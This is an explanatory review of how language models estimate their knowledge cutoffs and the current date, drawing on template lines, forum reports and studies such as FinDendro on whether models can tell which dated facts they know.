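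*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) points out that web collections hold more recent documents than old ones, because people update old pages and publish more each year. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that documents from the previous five years dominate RedPajama and OSCAR, two web datasets. But recent documents are often about earlier years. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data run to 2023.

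### What an effective cutoff leaves out

A model can know about events later than the Wikipedia pages it predicts best. Llama 3.1 8B has its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia pages from May 2019, but in a test by Pęzik and colleagues, its post-trained version could answer questions about news up to March 2023. Perplexity is lowest for the version of a page that the model predicts best, which depends on how many copies of each version were in the training data. To answer a news question, the model needs only to have seen enough text about one event. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, across 13 base models, perplexity-based estimates of when the training data ended were off by an average of 2.7 years, while estimates based on verb tenses were off by about 10 months.

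Old text clearly affects a base model's answers. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly 20,000 questions whose correct answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted the facts of 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on answers from 2022, mainly ones it could already sometimes produce. Its score on the 2022 facts rose by up to 62%, even though the new questions mentioned no date. The model had therefore already learned many of the newer facts but tended to give older ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that recent years are less well represented in the training data, but did not check this.

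Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same tendency in OLMo 2. They gave the base models unfinished sentences about the "most recent" holder of a title, such as the host of the Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts and an older one for 81%. After the models were fine-tuned on example conversations, 25% of the answers were current, and the models declined to answer 54% of the questions.

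If a model took its cutoff directly from such answers or from the text it predicts best, it should give a date around 2019. But Llama 3.1 8B gave December 2023, and none of the 35 models that Pęzik and colleagues asked gave a date before 2021. Something else must therefore correct for the old text or supply the date.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a few models whose training data is undisclosed. Mistral's model and Llama 2 had much earlier effective cutoffs for Wikipedia than their official dates, and the test placed Gemma's, from Google, at roughly 2021. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), co-author Marc Marone says the team could not verify these results as it could for OLMo. The same limitation applies to most of the models with known self-reports, because their developers have not published the training data.

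### Dates copied from older assistants

If a model copied its cutoff date from training text about another assistant, the date would nearly always be too early. That assistant came out before the model's training text ends, and the assistant's cutoff is earlier still. Copying should also lead unrelated models to give the same wrong month if they learned from text about the same famous assistant.

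The self-reports that Pęzik and colleagues collected contain such repetitions:

| Model | Developer | Self-reported | Last measured changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Sep 2021 | Jul 2023 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat | Sep 2021 | Jan 2023 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | Oct 2021 | Feb 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Oct 2021 | Sep 2023 |
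| Nova Pro | Amazon | Oct 2023 | May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Oct 2023 | Jul 2024 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral | Oct 2023 | Jan 2023 |

September 2021 was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 and, at first, of GPT-4, so it was the right answer for ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, during its first months. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave that date as one of its two answers. Five models from four other companies gave October 2023, the published cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o, although their measured cutoffs range from January 2023 to January 2025.

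If models inferred their cutoffs and were eight or nine months too early, those with knowledge ending in 2023 should mostly have given dates in 2022 or early 2023. Only one of the 35 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a date in 2022. Ministral 8B's answer is later than its measured cutoff, which is further evidence for copying because thin coverage and old text could only have made an inferred date earlier. However, that measured cutoff is doubtful.

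The evidence for copying is still circumstantial. October 2021 is one month later than the GPT-3.5 date, and copying doesn't explain the extra month. OpenAI made three of the five models in the table that gave a 2021 date, so the date may have come from the company's own older training conversations rather than from the web. Matches with published dates are also easy to find. Five of the eight months from January to August 2024 are a developer's date for at least one model on the list, so a match in that period is weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave April 2024, the stated cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may have learned the date from text about its predecessor, or the match may be a coincidence.

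Copying fits the largest errors best, particularly those of the gpt-oss models and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini placed its cutoff two years too early, while GPT-4o, which has the same stated cutoff, was exactly right. Thin coverage or old text would not easily produce that difference. Thin coverage could reasonably explain errors of a few months, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's six-month error, but copying a date from a recent predecessor would produce similar errors.

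### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the causes, researchers could train several copies of an open model, such as OLMo 2, and change one thing about the data each time. They would then ask every copy for its training cutoff, in many wordings and without a system prompt. The explanations predict different results:

| Change to the training data | If coverage is the cause | If old versions are the cause | If copying is the cause |
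|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of text about each month's events | Later date | Little change | Little change |
| Only the newest version of each document | Little change | Later date | Little change |
| Every cutoff stated for another assistant becomes March 2018 | Little change | Little change | March 2018 |

The March 2018 test is the most decisive, because neither of the other explanations would produce that month. Researchers would have to change the dates in both the pretraining and post-training data, since text about other assistants can enter at either stage. They could then repeat the test, changing the dates in only one stage, to find which stage the date comes from.

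Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a related experiment on the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters. They shifted every number from 1000 to 9999 in the post-training conversations by a fixed amount, then asked the model what year it was. In all eight versions, the answer was within one year of the shifted date. With a shift of 200 years, the model answered 2223. Evidently, a small amount of post-training text can override the dates in a much larger amount of pretraining text.

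They also trained a version without the conversations that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed about a quarter of the examples. With no years in its post-training data, that model answered 2021, about two years before the end of its pretraining data. A control model trained on the full set answered 2023. Thin coverage, old text or statements by older assistants in the pretraining data could each have caused the lag. The experiment also concerned the current year rather than the training cutoff, and the shift changed all years at once, so it doesn't show whether a few sentences about another assistant's cutoff would change a model's answer about its own.

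## What are models told about themselves, and what happens when they are not told?

A developer can give a model its name, maker and training cutoff by putting them in the text that precedes every conversation, or by fine-tuning the model on example questions and answers that contain them. Either way, the model can then state its cutoff exactly, even if it cannot detect where its knowledge ends.

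### Cutoff lines in templates

A language model continues a single text, so software uses a chat template to turn a conversation into one. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and some developers also put facts about the model in it. In the basic example on Meta's *Llama 3.1* page, the conversation opens with "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023", followed by a line giving the current date.

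A model can receive the cutoff line even when nobody has written a system prompt. The code in *chat template.jinja*, a user's copy of a Llama 3 template on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, adds the line in every case. It also contains a fixed date, 26 July 2024, apparently for software that doesn't supply the current one. On such software, a Llama model would receive 26 July 2024 as the current date even years later.

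This probably explains why both versions of Llama 3.1 gave Pęzik and colleagues exactly the published date. A researcher could check this by changing the month in the line and asking again. GPT-4o's answer changed when Paleka and colleagues put a different cutoff in its system prompt.

OpenAI's format for the gpt-oss models includes similar lines, "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06" and the current date. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without the format. A model with the cutoff line in its prompt only has to copy the date, so gpt-oss-120b's answer of September 2021 suggests that Pęzik and colleagues ran it without that line. If so, the model made the 33-month error without being given the date, and people who use the full format should rarely see it.

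For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page suggests a system prompt that gives the model's name and a cutoff of August 2024. An operator who writes a different system prompt may leave both out.

Other developers use cutoff lines too. Yesilyurt (2026), in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, found one in the template of MiniMax M3 (January 2026) and others in the system prompts that Alibaba adds for its Qwen models. The lines for Qwen 3.5 and later models give only the year 2026. One of those models has the date 15 February 2026 in its name, so its training data can cover at most about six weeks of that year.

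### The same model with and without the line

Whether a model is told its cutoff can depend on where someone uses it. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. These prompts don't apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, so the same Claude model may not have the date in another company's product.

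In a July 2024 prompt on its *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* page, Anthropic gives Claude the current date and tells it that its knowledge was last updated in August 2023. It also tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from the current date. In the later prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists the current Claude models by name and warns the model that earlier messages in a conversation may correctly state a different cutoff, because users can switch models partway through.

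For *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, the blogger sphelps asked several chatbots in May 2026 what they could infer about the present. Claude Opus 4.7 cited a line in its system prompt that put its cutoff at the end of January 2026, which matches the month Anthropic publishes. GPT-5.5 cited lines giving its name and the date, 9 May 2026. A model can invent quotations from its prompt, as sphelps acknowledges, but neither model could have learned that day's date in training.

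A line of this kind would also explain the most consistent answers in Vasilyev's daily test, which were May 2026 from Claude Opus 5 and January 2026 from Claude Sonnet 5. Both months match the reliable knowledge cutoffs that Anthropic lists for these models.

The case of GPT-4o mini comes closest to comparing one model with and without a stated cutoff. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer sent the model a nearly empty system message. The model replied "Yes, that's correct!" and added that its information went up to October 2023, as if someone had just told it so. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company was adding a sentence with the cutoff to the developer's message. The employee wrote that without this sentence, the model doesn't know the limit of its knowledge and makes more mistakes about events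 from the last year.

With the sentence, GPT-4o mini correctly gave its cutoff as October 2023. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues it gave October 2021, so the sentence was probably missing there. In another reply in the thread, a user added an instruction not to believe the sentence, and a GPT-4o model gave its cutoff as January 2022. This is similar but weaker evidence, because the instruction itself may have prompted a different date.

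### Facts added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning stores the facts in the model's parameters instead. The developer writes questions such as "Who made you?", pairs each with the right answer and mixes the pairs into the post-training conversations. Ai2 includes hard-coded examples like these in the public post-training data for its Tülu 3 and OLMo models. Post-training can also supply dates. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in OLMo 2's post-training conversations, the year the model gave shifted with them.

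An operator who replaces the system prompt removes any facts in it, but fine-tuned facts remain. They are harder to correct, because the developer has to train the model again instead of editing a line. They also cover only what the developer thought to include. A model fine-tuned on its name and maker may still have no source for its cutoff, and will answer questions about it from the rest of its training data.

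Yesilyurt reports that Qwen's maintainers do not train their models to identify themselves, and that they warn users not to rely on the cutoffs the models give.

Both methods produce exact answers, so you can't tell from an exact answer which one the developer used. With an open model such as Llama 3.1, you can check by deleting the cutoff line from the template. If the model still gives December 2023, the date is in its parameters. If it gives another date, the exact answer came from that line.

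### GPT-5.5 and June 2024

A supplied date can also be wrong. On 28 May 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum started the thread *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026) after asking GPT-5.5 for its training cutoff. The model answered June 2024 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and on the ChatGPT website with a personal account, but August 2025 on the website with a business account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists 1 December 2025, so the answers were about eighteen months and four months too early.

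The user suspected that OpenAI was secretly running an older model, and the model's other answers seemed to support this. When asked for the latest OpenAI model without web search, it named GPT-4o, from May 2024. When another user asked for news of the war in Ukraine, its answer covered events only up to June 2024.

An outdated line in a hidden system prompt is a likelier explanation. *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, an earlier report by the forum user dmarkin, described the same date in GPT-5.4, the previous model. GPT-5.4 attributed the date to its system prompt and would not reliably state later facts. A second person reproduced the behaviour and noted that the published cutoff was 31 August 2025. But another user in the thread had obtained news up to June 2025 from GPT-5.4 without web search. The model's training data evidently covered events after June 2024,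 and the line seems to have made the model less likely to use that information.

The same month appears in *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the prompt that ChatGPT used for GPT-5 in August 2025. Together with OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, this makes four models with one date:

| Model | Cutoff in the prompt or answer | Published cutoff | Months too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2024-06 (prompt) | June 2024 | 0 |
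| GPT-5 | 2024-06 (unofficial copy of prompt) | 30 September 2024 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2024-06 (prompt, as reported by the model) | 31 August 2025 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2024 (answer) | 1 December 2025 | 18 |

The pattern would make sense if the line was correct for gpt-oss and OpenAI then copied it from model to model without updating it. The business account's answer of August 2025 may have a similar origin, since that is GPT-5.4's published cutoff.

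OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a member of its staff said the cause could be an outdated self-report, the routing of questions to a different model, or an error in the documentation or interface. Users could narrow these down by asking about specific events from late 2025 with web search off. A correct answer would show that the model has the newer knowledge, but a failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the line itself may keep the model from using what it knows.

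The date line can also conflict with a developer's instructions. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer told four models to act as if the date were 6 February 2026. Three gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, and its explanation was that OpenAI's own system message contained that date and took priority.

### What developers publish

A model's answer about its cutoff depends so much on its prompt that the developer's documentation is a better source. OpenAI gives one date for each model, precise to the day. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026.

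Anthropic's current overview lists a single date, June 2026, for all four models in the main range. Anthropic refers readers to a separate site, its Transparency Hub, for each model's reliable knowledge and training data cutoffs. These two cutoffs are easy to confuse. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yesilyurt lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the training data, but Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of the training data.

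Google also lists a cutoff on each model's page. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, has no central list, so Yesilyurt had to rely on technical reviews that cited the company's specifications for Kimi K2.6. MiniMax leaves cutoffs out of its release notes, so a user has to find them in the templates.

The time between cutoff and release varies widely:

| Model | Published or reported cutoff | Release | Approximate gap |
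|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 5 months |
| MiniMax M3 | January 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 months |

A recent release date is therefore a poor guide to how recent a model's training text is. Every model is released some months after that text ends, so unless its prompt or a tool supplies the date, it has to estimate how much time has passed.

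### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, and saw what can happen when a model isn't given the date. He told it the year was 2025, but it did not accept this. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and accused Karpathy of trickery. It rejected his repeated attempts to prove the date, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

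Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Once it was on, the model found the current date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the phrase "a massive case of temporal shock" from its reply.

Press accounts say Gemini 3's pretraining data ended in 2024, while Yesilyurt gives January 2025 as Google's published cutoff for the Gemini 3 models. If the January 2025 cutoff is right, the current year could not have been 2024, since nobody can use a model before its training data ends. The model seems to have treated the last year its training data covered well as the present.

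Two other reports describe the same mistake in ordinary work. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user noticed that Gemini 2.5 had attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the computer's clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because it was set in 2025.

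Whether a model accepts a date seems to depend as much on the source as on the date itself. In the forum test with four models, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 6 February 2026 from the system prompt and reported 100% confidence. Gemini 3 rejected the date that Karpathy gave as a user. The comparison isn't exact, because the system prompt only required the model to behave as though the date were true.

### Estimating today's date

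A model without a date can do better than assume that no time has passed since its cutoff. So can a person who knows only the cutoff that a model reports. The estimate is

today ≈ self-reported cutoff + early bias + gap before release + L/2,

where L is the length of time that the model stays in use. Here is the calculation for GPT-5.5's answer of June 2024:

1. Add 10 months for the early bias, the average error against developers' dates in the test by Pęzik and colleagues. This gives April 2025. The step assumes that the model errs as much as those models did and that nobody supplied the date.
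2. Add 5 months for the gap before release, which gives September 2025. This assumes a gap like those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it would be 11 months too short.
3. Add half of the time in use. Anthropic undertakes not to retire Claude Fable 5 until at least a year after its release, so 12 months is a reasonable low figure for L. Half of that is 6 months, which gives March 2026. This assumes that people use the model equally often throughout the year, so that a conversation falls, on average, in the middle.

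The user posted the report on 28 May 2026, so the estimate is only about two months early. It was this close by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. The answer was 18 months too early rather than 10, and GPT-5.5 had been out for five weeks rather than six months.

Applying the same steps to the business account's answer of August 2025 gives May 2027, which is a year too late. The account's answer was only four months too early, so the correction for bias was too large. If the cutoff comes from the developer's documentation, the first step should be left out. For GPT-5.5, the published date then gives November 2026, which is still more than five months late because the report came so soon after release.

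The third assumption is the least realistic. Many users move to a new model when it comes out, and Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Claude Fable 5 after less than three months. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date is therefore more likely to be using a recently released model than the formula assumes. But a company that has built a product on one model may keep using that model until the developer withdraws it, so for that product the 6 months could be too short.

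## Can a model tell which facts it knows?

A model that gives the wrong cutoff might still be able to tell whether it has learned a particular fact, just as someone who can't say when they stopped following football may still know whether they remember a particular result. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, by Lingfei Qian and colleagues, tests models for this ability with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from January 1999 to September 2026. The ability matters because researchers often test a model as a forecaster by asking it to predict past events, and the test is fair only if the model hasn't already learned what happened.

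### How FinDendro works

FinDendro contains 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation and exchange rates, and 540 month-end share prices of large companies. The other 333 facts are about whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised, lowered or kept its interest rate unchanged in a given month. Agencies later revise many of their figures, so the correct answer is always the figure published at the time. A numerical question has four options, about one typical monthly change apart, and a question about the Federal Reserve has three.

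For each fact, the model answers four separate prompts by choosing one letter. For US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, they are:

1. Value: what was inflation in June 2023? The options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
2. Recall: the same question, but each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess.
3. Predict: the model predicts inflation in June 2023. Each value comes either with a statement that the model already knows the outcome or with one that it doesn't.
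4. Dated prediction: the same as Predict, but the prompt first tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

Two shortcuts would let a model score well without remembering anything. Repeating the previous month's value is enough to pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues leave those out of the accuracy score, which keeps 1,007. Answering that the Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged is right in 78% of months. To counter this, they give equal weight to the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months, so that always answering "unchanged" scores only a third. Random guessing on the remaining 1,340 facts then gives

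(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

### What models know and what they claim to know

The table shows accuracy on the plain value question, with the claims taken from the Recall prompt.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when disclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
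| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

When GPT-5 answers that it doesn't know a fact, it still picks the right value 61% of the time. For example, it answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but picked the correct value, $55.51, as its guess. When the prompt set the date to 31 December 2020, it again answered that it did not know and "predicted" $55.51. With four options, one correct guess could be luck, but chance can't explain 61% over hundreds of facts.

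The two small Qwen models have the opposite problem. They claim to know roughly 70% of the facts, but their accuracy is not far above chance and is nearly the same for the facts they claim to know as for those they say they don't.

Comparing GPT-5's accuracy of 76% with its claim rate of 38% exaggerates how much it underclaims, for two reasons. The accuracy covers the 1,340 controlled facts, whereas the claims cover all 2,226. On the controlled facts alone, GPT-5 claims to know about 45%, as a breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies. Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with 27% success, its accuracy is k + 0.27 × (1 − k), so an accuracy of 76% means that k is about 67%. With both corrections, the four large models compare as follows:

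| Model | Estimated share known | Share claimed, same facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 52% |

By these rough estimates, only GPT-5 clearly knows more facts than it claims to. But even a model that claims to know the right number of facts can be wrong about which ones it knows. When DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know a fact, it was wrong 35% of the time.

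The underclaiming was greatest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For Federal Reserve decisions, claims and accuracy were at most 16 points apart in all four large models.

### Is a denial just reasonable caution?

Picking a value from four options is easier than knowing it. A model might remember Intel's approximate share price, rule out three of the four prices, and still be right to say it doesn't know the closing price to the cent.

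A simple calculation shows how good such a rough memory would have to be. Suppose the model's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the options are a distance d apart, and the model picks the nearest one. If the true value is the highest or lowest option, the model is right with probability Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If it is one of the middle two, an error in either direction can mislead the model, and the probability is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. Each case occurs half the time, so the accuracy is

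(3Φ(d/2σ) − 1) / 2.

GPT-5 was 75% accurate on facts that it said it did not know but that came from the period its knowledge covers. That accuracy requires σ to be about half of d, so a memory that is typically wrong by half a normal monthly change would be enough to explain the score.

Tests without answer options show that models remember some figures exactly and others only vaguely. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for exact historical values. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.37% for Meta's share price, but 36% for Apple's, whose price history is much longer. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled inflation and unemployment accurately but missed most of the short-term swings in economic growth. Its growth figures also mixed the first published numbers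 with later revisions. Low confidence is therefore reasonable when a model with that kind of memory is asked for the first published figure, which FinDendro counts as correct.

A confidence rating from 0 to 100 might capture vague knowledge better than a yes-or-no answer about whether the model knows a fact. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for such a rating with every answer. For Microsoft's share price, higher confidence went with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.65), but for the S&P 500 index the correlation was only −0.14.

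Caution is therefore a plausible explanation for many of GPT-5's denials, but it can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B and the Qwen models so often claim to know facts they don't. Even if caution explains the denials, they don't help someone testing forecasts, because a rough memory of the outcome is enough to give the model an unfair advantage.

### Do the claims show where knowledge ends?

GPT-5 is 34 points more accurate on facts it claims to know than on facts it claims not to know. Part of that difference comes from the dates, because GPT-5 claims to know almost nothing from after its cutoff, and it could do so using only the date in the question. Qian and colleagues therefore compared facts from the same period, using half-years from 2021 onwards and five-year blocks before that. The difference was then 18 points for GPT-5, 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 39 for GPT-4o and 28 for Llama 3.3 70B, all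 statistically distinguishable from zero.

The claims therefore carry some information beyond the date, but they may not depend on the individual fact, because each period mixes share prices with other kinds of facts. A model that always denied knowing share prices, and knew them less well than other facts, would show a difference even if its claims didn't depend on whether it knew a particular price. Comparing facts of one kind within one period would test this.

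To find where knowledge ends, Qian and colleagues took each model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as its normal level, B, and set a threshold halfway between that level and chance:

0.27 + (B − 0.27) / 2.

For a model with a normal accuracy of 80%, the threshold is about 54%. A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter when its two-quarter average accuracy is above the threshold. Its claims end in the last quarter when it claims to know more than half its usual share of facts. Qian and colleagues also asked each model directly for its cutoff.

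| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported | Developer-stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Sep 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jul 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Jan–Mar 2023 | Apr–Jun 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Apr–Jun 2021 | Jan–Mar 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 |

For GPT-5, all four dates nearly agree, and the self-reported cutoff is a month later than OpenAI's date. Llama 3.3 70B reports exactly Meta's date, but its accuracy falls to chance on facts from after mid-2021, and it still reports knowing facts from the next seven quarters.

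Llama 3.3 70B's early date depends partly on the kind of fact. In LLMLagBench, the related Llama 3.1 70B could answer news questions up to September 2023. Llama 3.3 70B may have read plenty of text about 2022 without retaining that year's exact prices and rates. If it claims to know facts from any period that seems familiar, that would explain why it claims to know figures from later dates than it actually does.

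The end dates also depend on the thresholds. Lowering both thresholds to a third of the normal level above their floor changed the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one quarter. Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

Even for GPT-5, whose claims and knowledge end in the same quarter, a single denial is weak evidence of which side of the boundary a fact is on. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the 1,109 controlled facts from before the boundary and practically all of the 231 after it, so about 69% of its denials were about facts from before the boundary.

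### Pretending that it is an earlier date

People who test forecasting often tell a model to answer as if it were living in the past. FinDendro's Predict and dated prediction prompts differ only in that instruction, so comparing them shows what the instruction changes.

| Model | Claims to know, without → with date | Correct, without → with date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
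| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

GPT-5 almost stops claiming to know the outcomes but picks the correct ones as often as before. Denying knowledge is a sensible response to the instruction, since nobody on 31 May 2023 could have known June's inflation. But the model doesn't follow the instruction when it chooses a value.

Whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later information can depend on where the instruction appears. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked for later figures on US economic growth. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the later quarters it answered. It declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters when the instruction was also in the user's message.

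Telling a model to pretend its cutoff is earlier works better when the question is directly about the later event. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of about 82.5% on factual questions, such as who the president is, and 70% on words with new meanings, such as "TikTok". The rate was 19.2% on questions about the consequences of a later event. For example, a model pretending its cutoff is in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

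Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, compared with 14–20% for GPT-4o. But on the factual and consequence questions, Gao and colleagues counted any change of answer as a success, so a model that recalls the delay but picks 2020 gets the same credit as one that has ignored the delay.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the pretended cutoff before answering. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on the consequence questions from 39% to 53%, under a stricter scoring rule that required the right answer for the pretended date. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its score from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later events.

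Giving a model the date can even strengthen the influence of its memory. Jia gave 15 models monthly economic data and asked for market predictions, with the date shown, hidden or replaced by a false one. Jia then measured how much more often each model predicted falling markets in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. Adding only the date widened this difference in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure.

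When Jia moved the dates by five and a half years, Claude Haiku 4.5's pessimism followed the false dates. The difference between its predictions for crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted them by the false dates than by the true ones. The model was evidently responding to what it remembered about the named period, even though the data came from another. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such response, although it could recall outcomes up to its stated cutoff, so a model doesn't always use what it can recall.

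### What this means for testing forecasts

Researchers who test forecasts on past events could drop every fact that a model labels as known and keep the rest. With GPT-5, this keeps 46% of the facts from before its boundary, and it still answers 75% of them correctly, compared with 33% of the facts it labels as unknown after the boundary. Telling the model to pretend that it is answering on an earlier date is no safer. Under that instruction, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers about facts from before the boundary as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy after the boundary was 39%, so a test on the earlier period would make it look about twice as good at forecasting.

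Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found the same problem with forecasts of world events. They asked nine models for probabilities on 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Telling the models to use only information from before 2023 removed 48% of their advantage on events from before their cutoffs. The rest remained, even though the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything later. Reasoning models kept a larger advantage than the others, although they had done better in the test by Gao and colleagues.

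Later questions may simply be harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about events in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. They attribute the difference to DeepSeek-V3.2's later cutoff, but that explanation is uncertain because DeepSeek publishes no cutoff for the model, and FinDendro puts the end of the model's financial knowledge before that quarter.

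In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) avoid the problem of difficulty by asking for the same forecast twice. They keep the economic statistics and the pretended cutoff fixed, and change only the stated current date, from the past to well after the model's release. A model that followed the cutoff should produce the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

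Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no instruction can solve this, because a correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from real or simulated ignorance. That is true of any single answer, but a sharp drop in accuracy at a model's measured boundary is still good evidence of memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prefer to test only on events after the cutoff. Qian and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the boundary on the relevant kind of fact and leaving a margin after it.

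However, few events have happened since a recent model's cutoff, so there is little to test it on. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes keeping the older questions and estimating how much memory has improved the score, so that researchers can subtract that amount. Researchers can also use a model trained only on text from before a fixed date. Qian and colleagues tried eleven of these, with training cutoffs from 2014 to 2022, but the models were small and scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

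Even with a clean training cutoff, a test can contain clues about later events. Paleka and colleagues point out that people who write questions about the past already know what happened, and may ask about an incident too specific for anyone to have thought of beforehand. A model that identifies the question as part of such a test can infer that the incident probably occurred. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned results that reflected later events.

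## Is the date stored inside the network?

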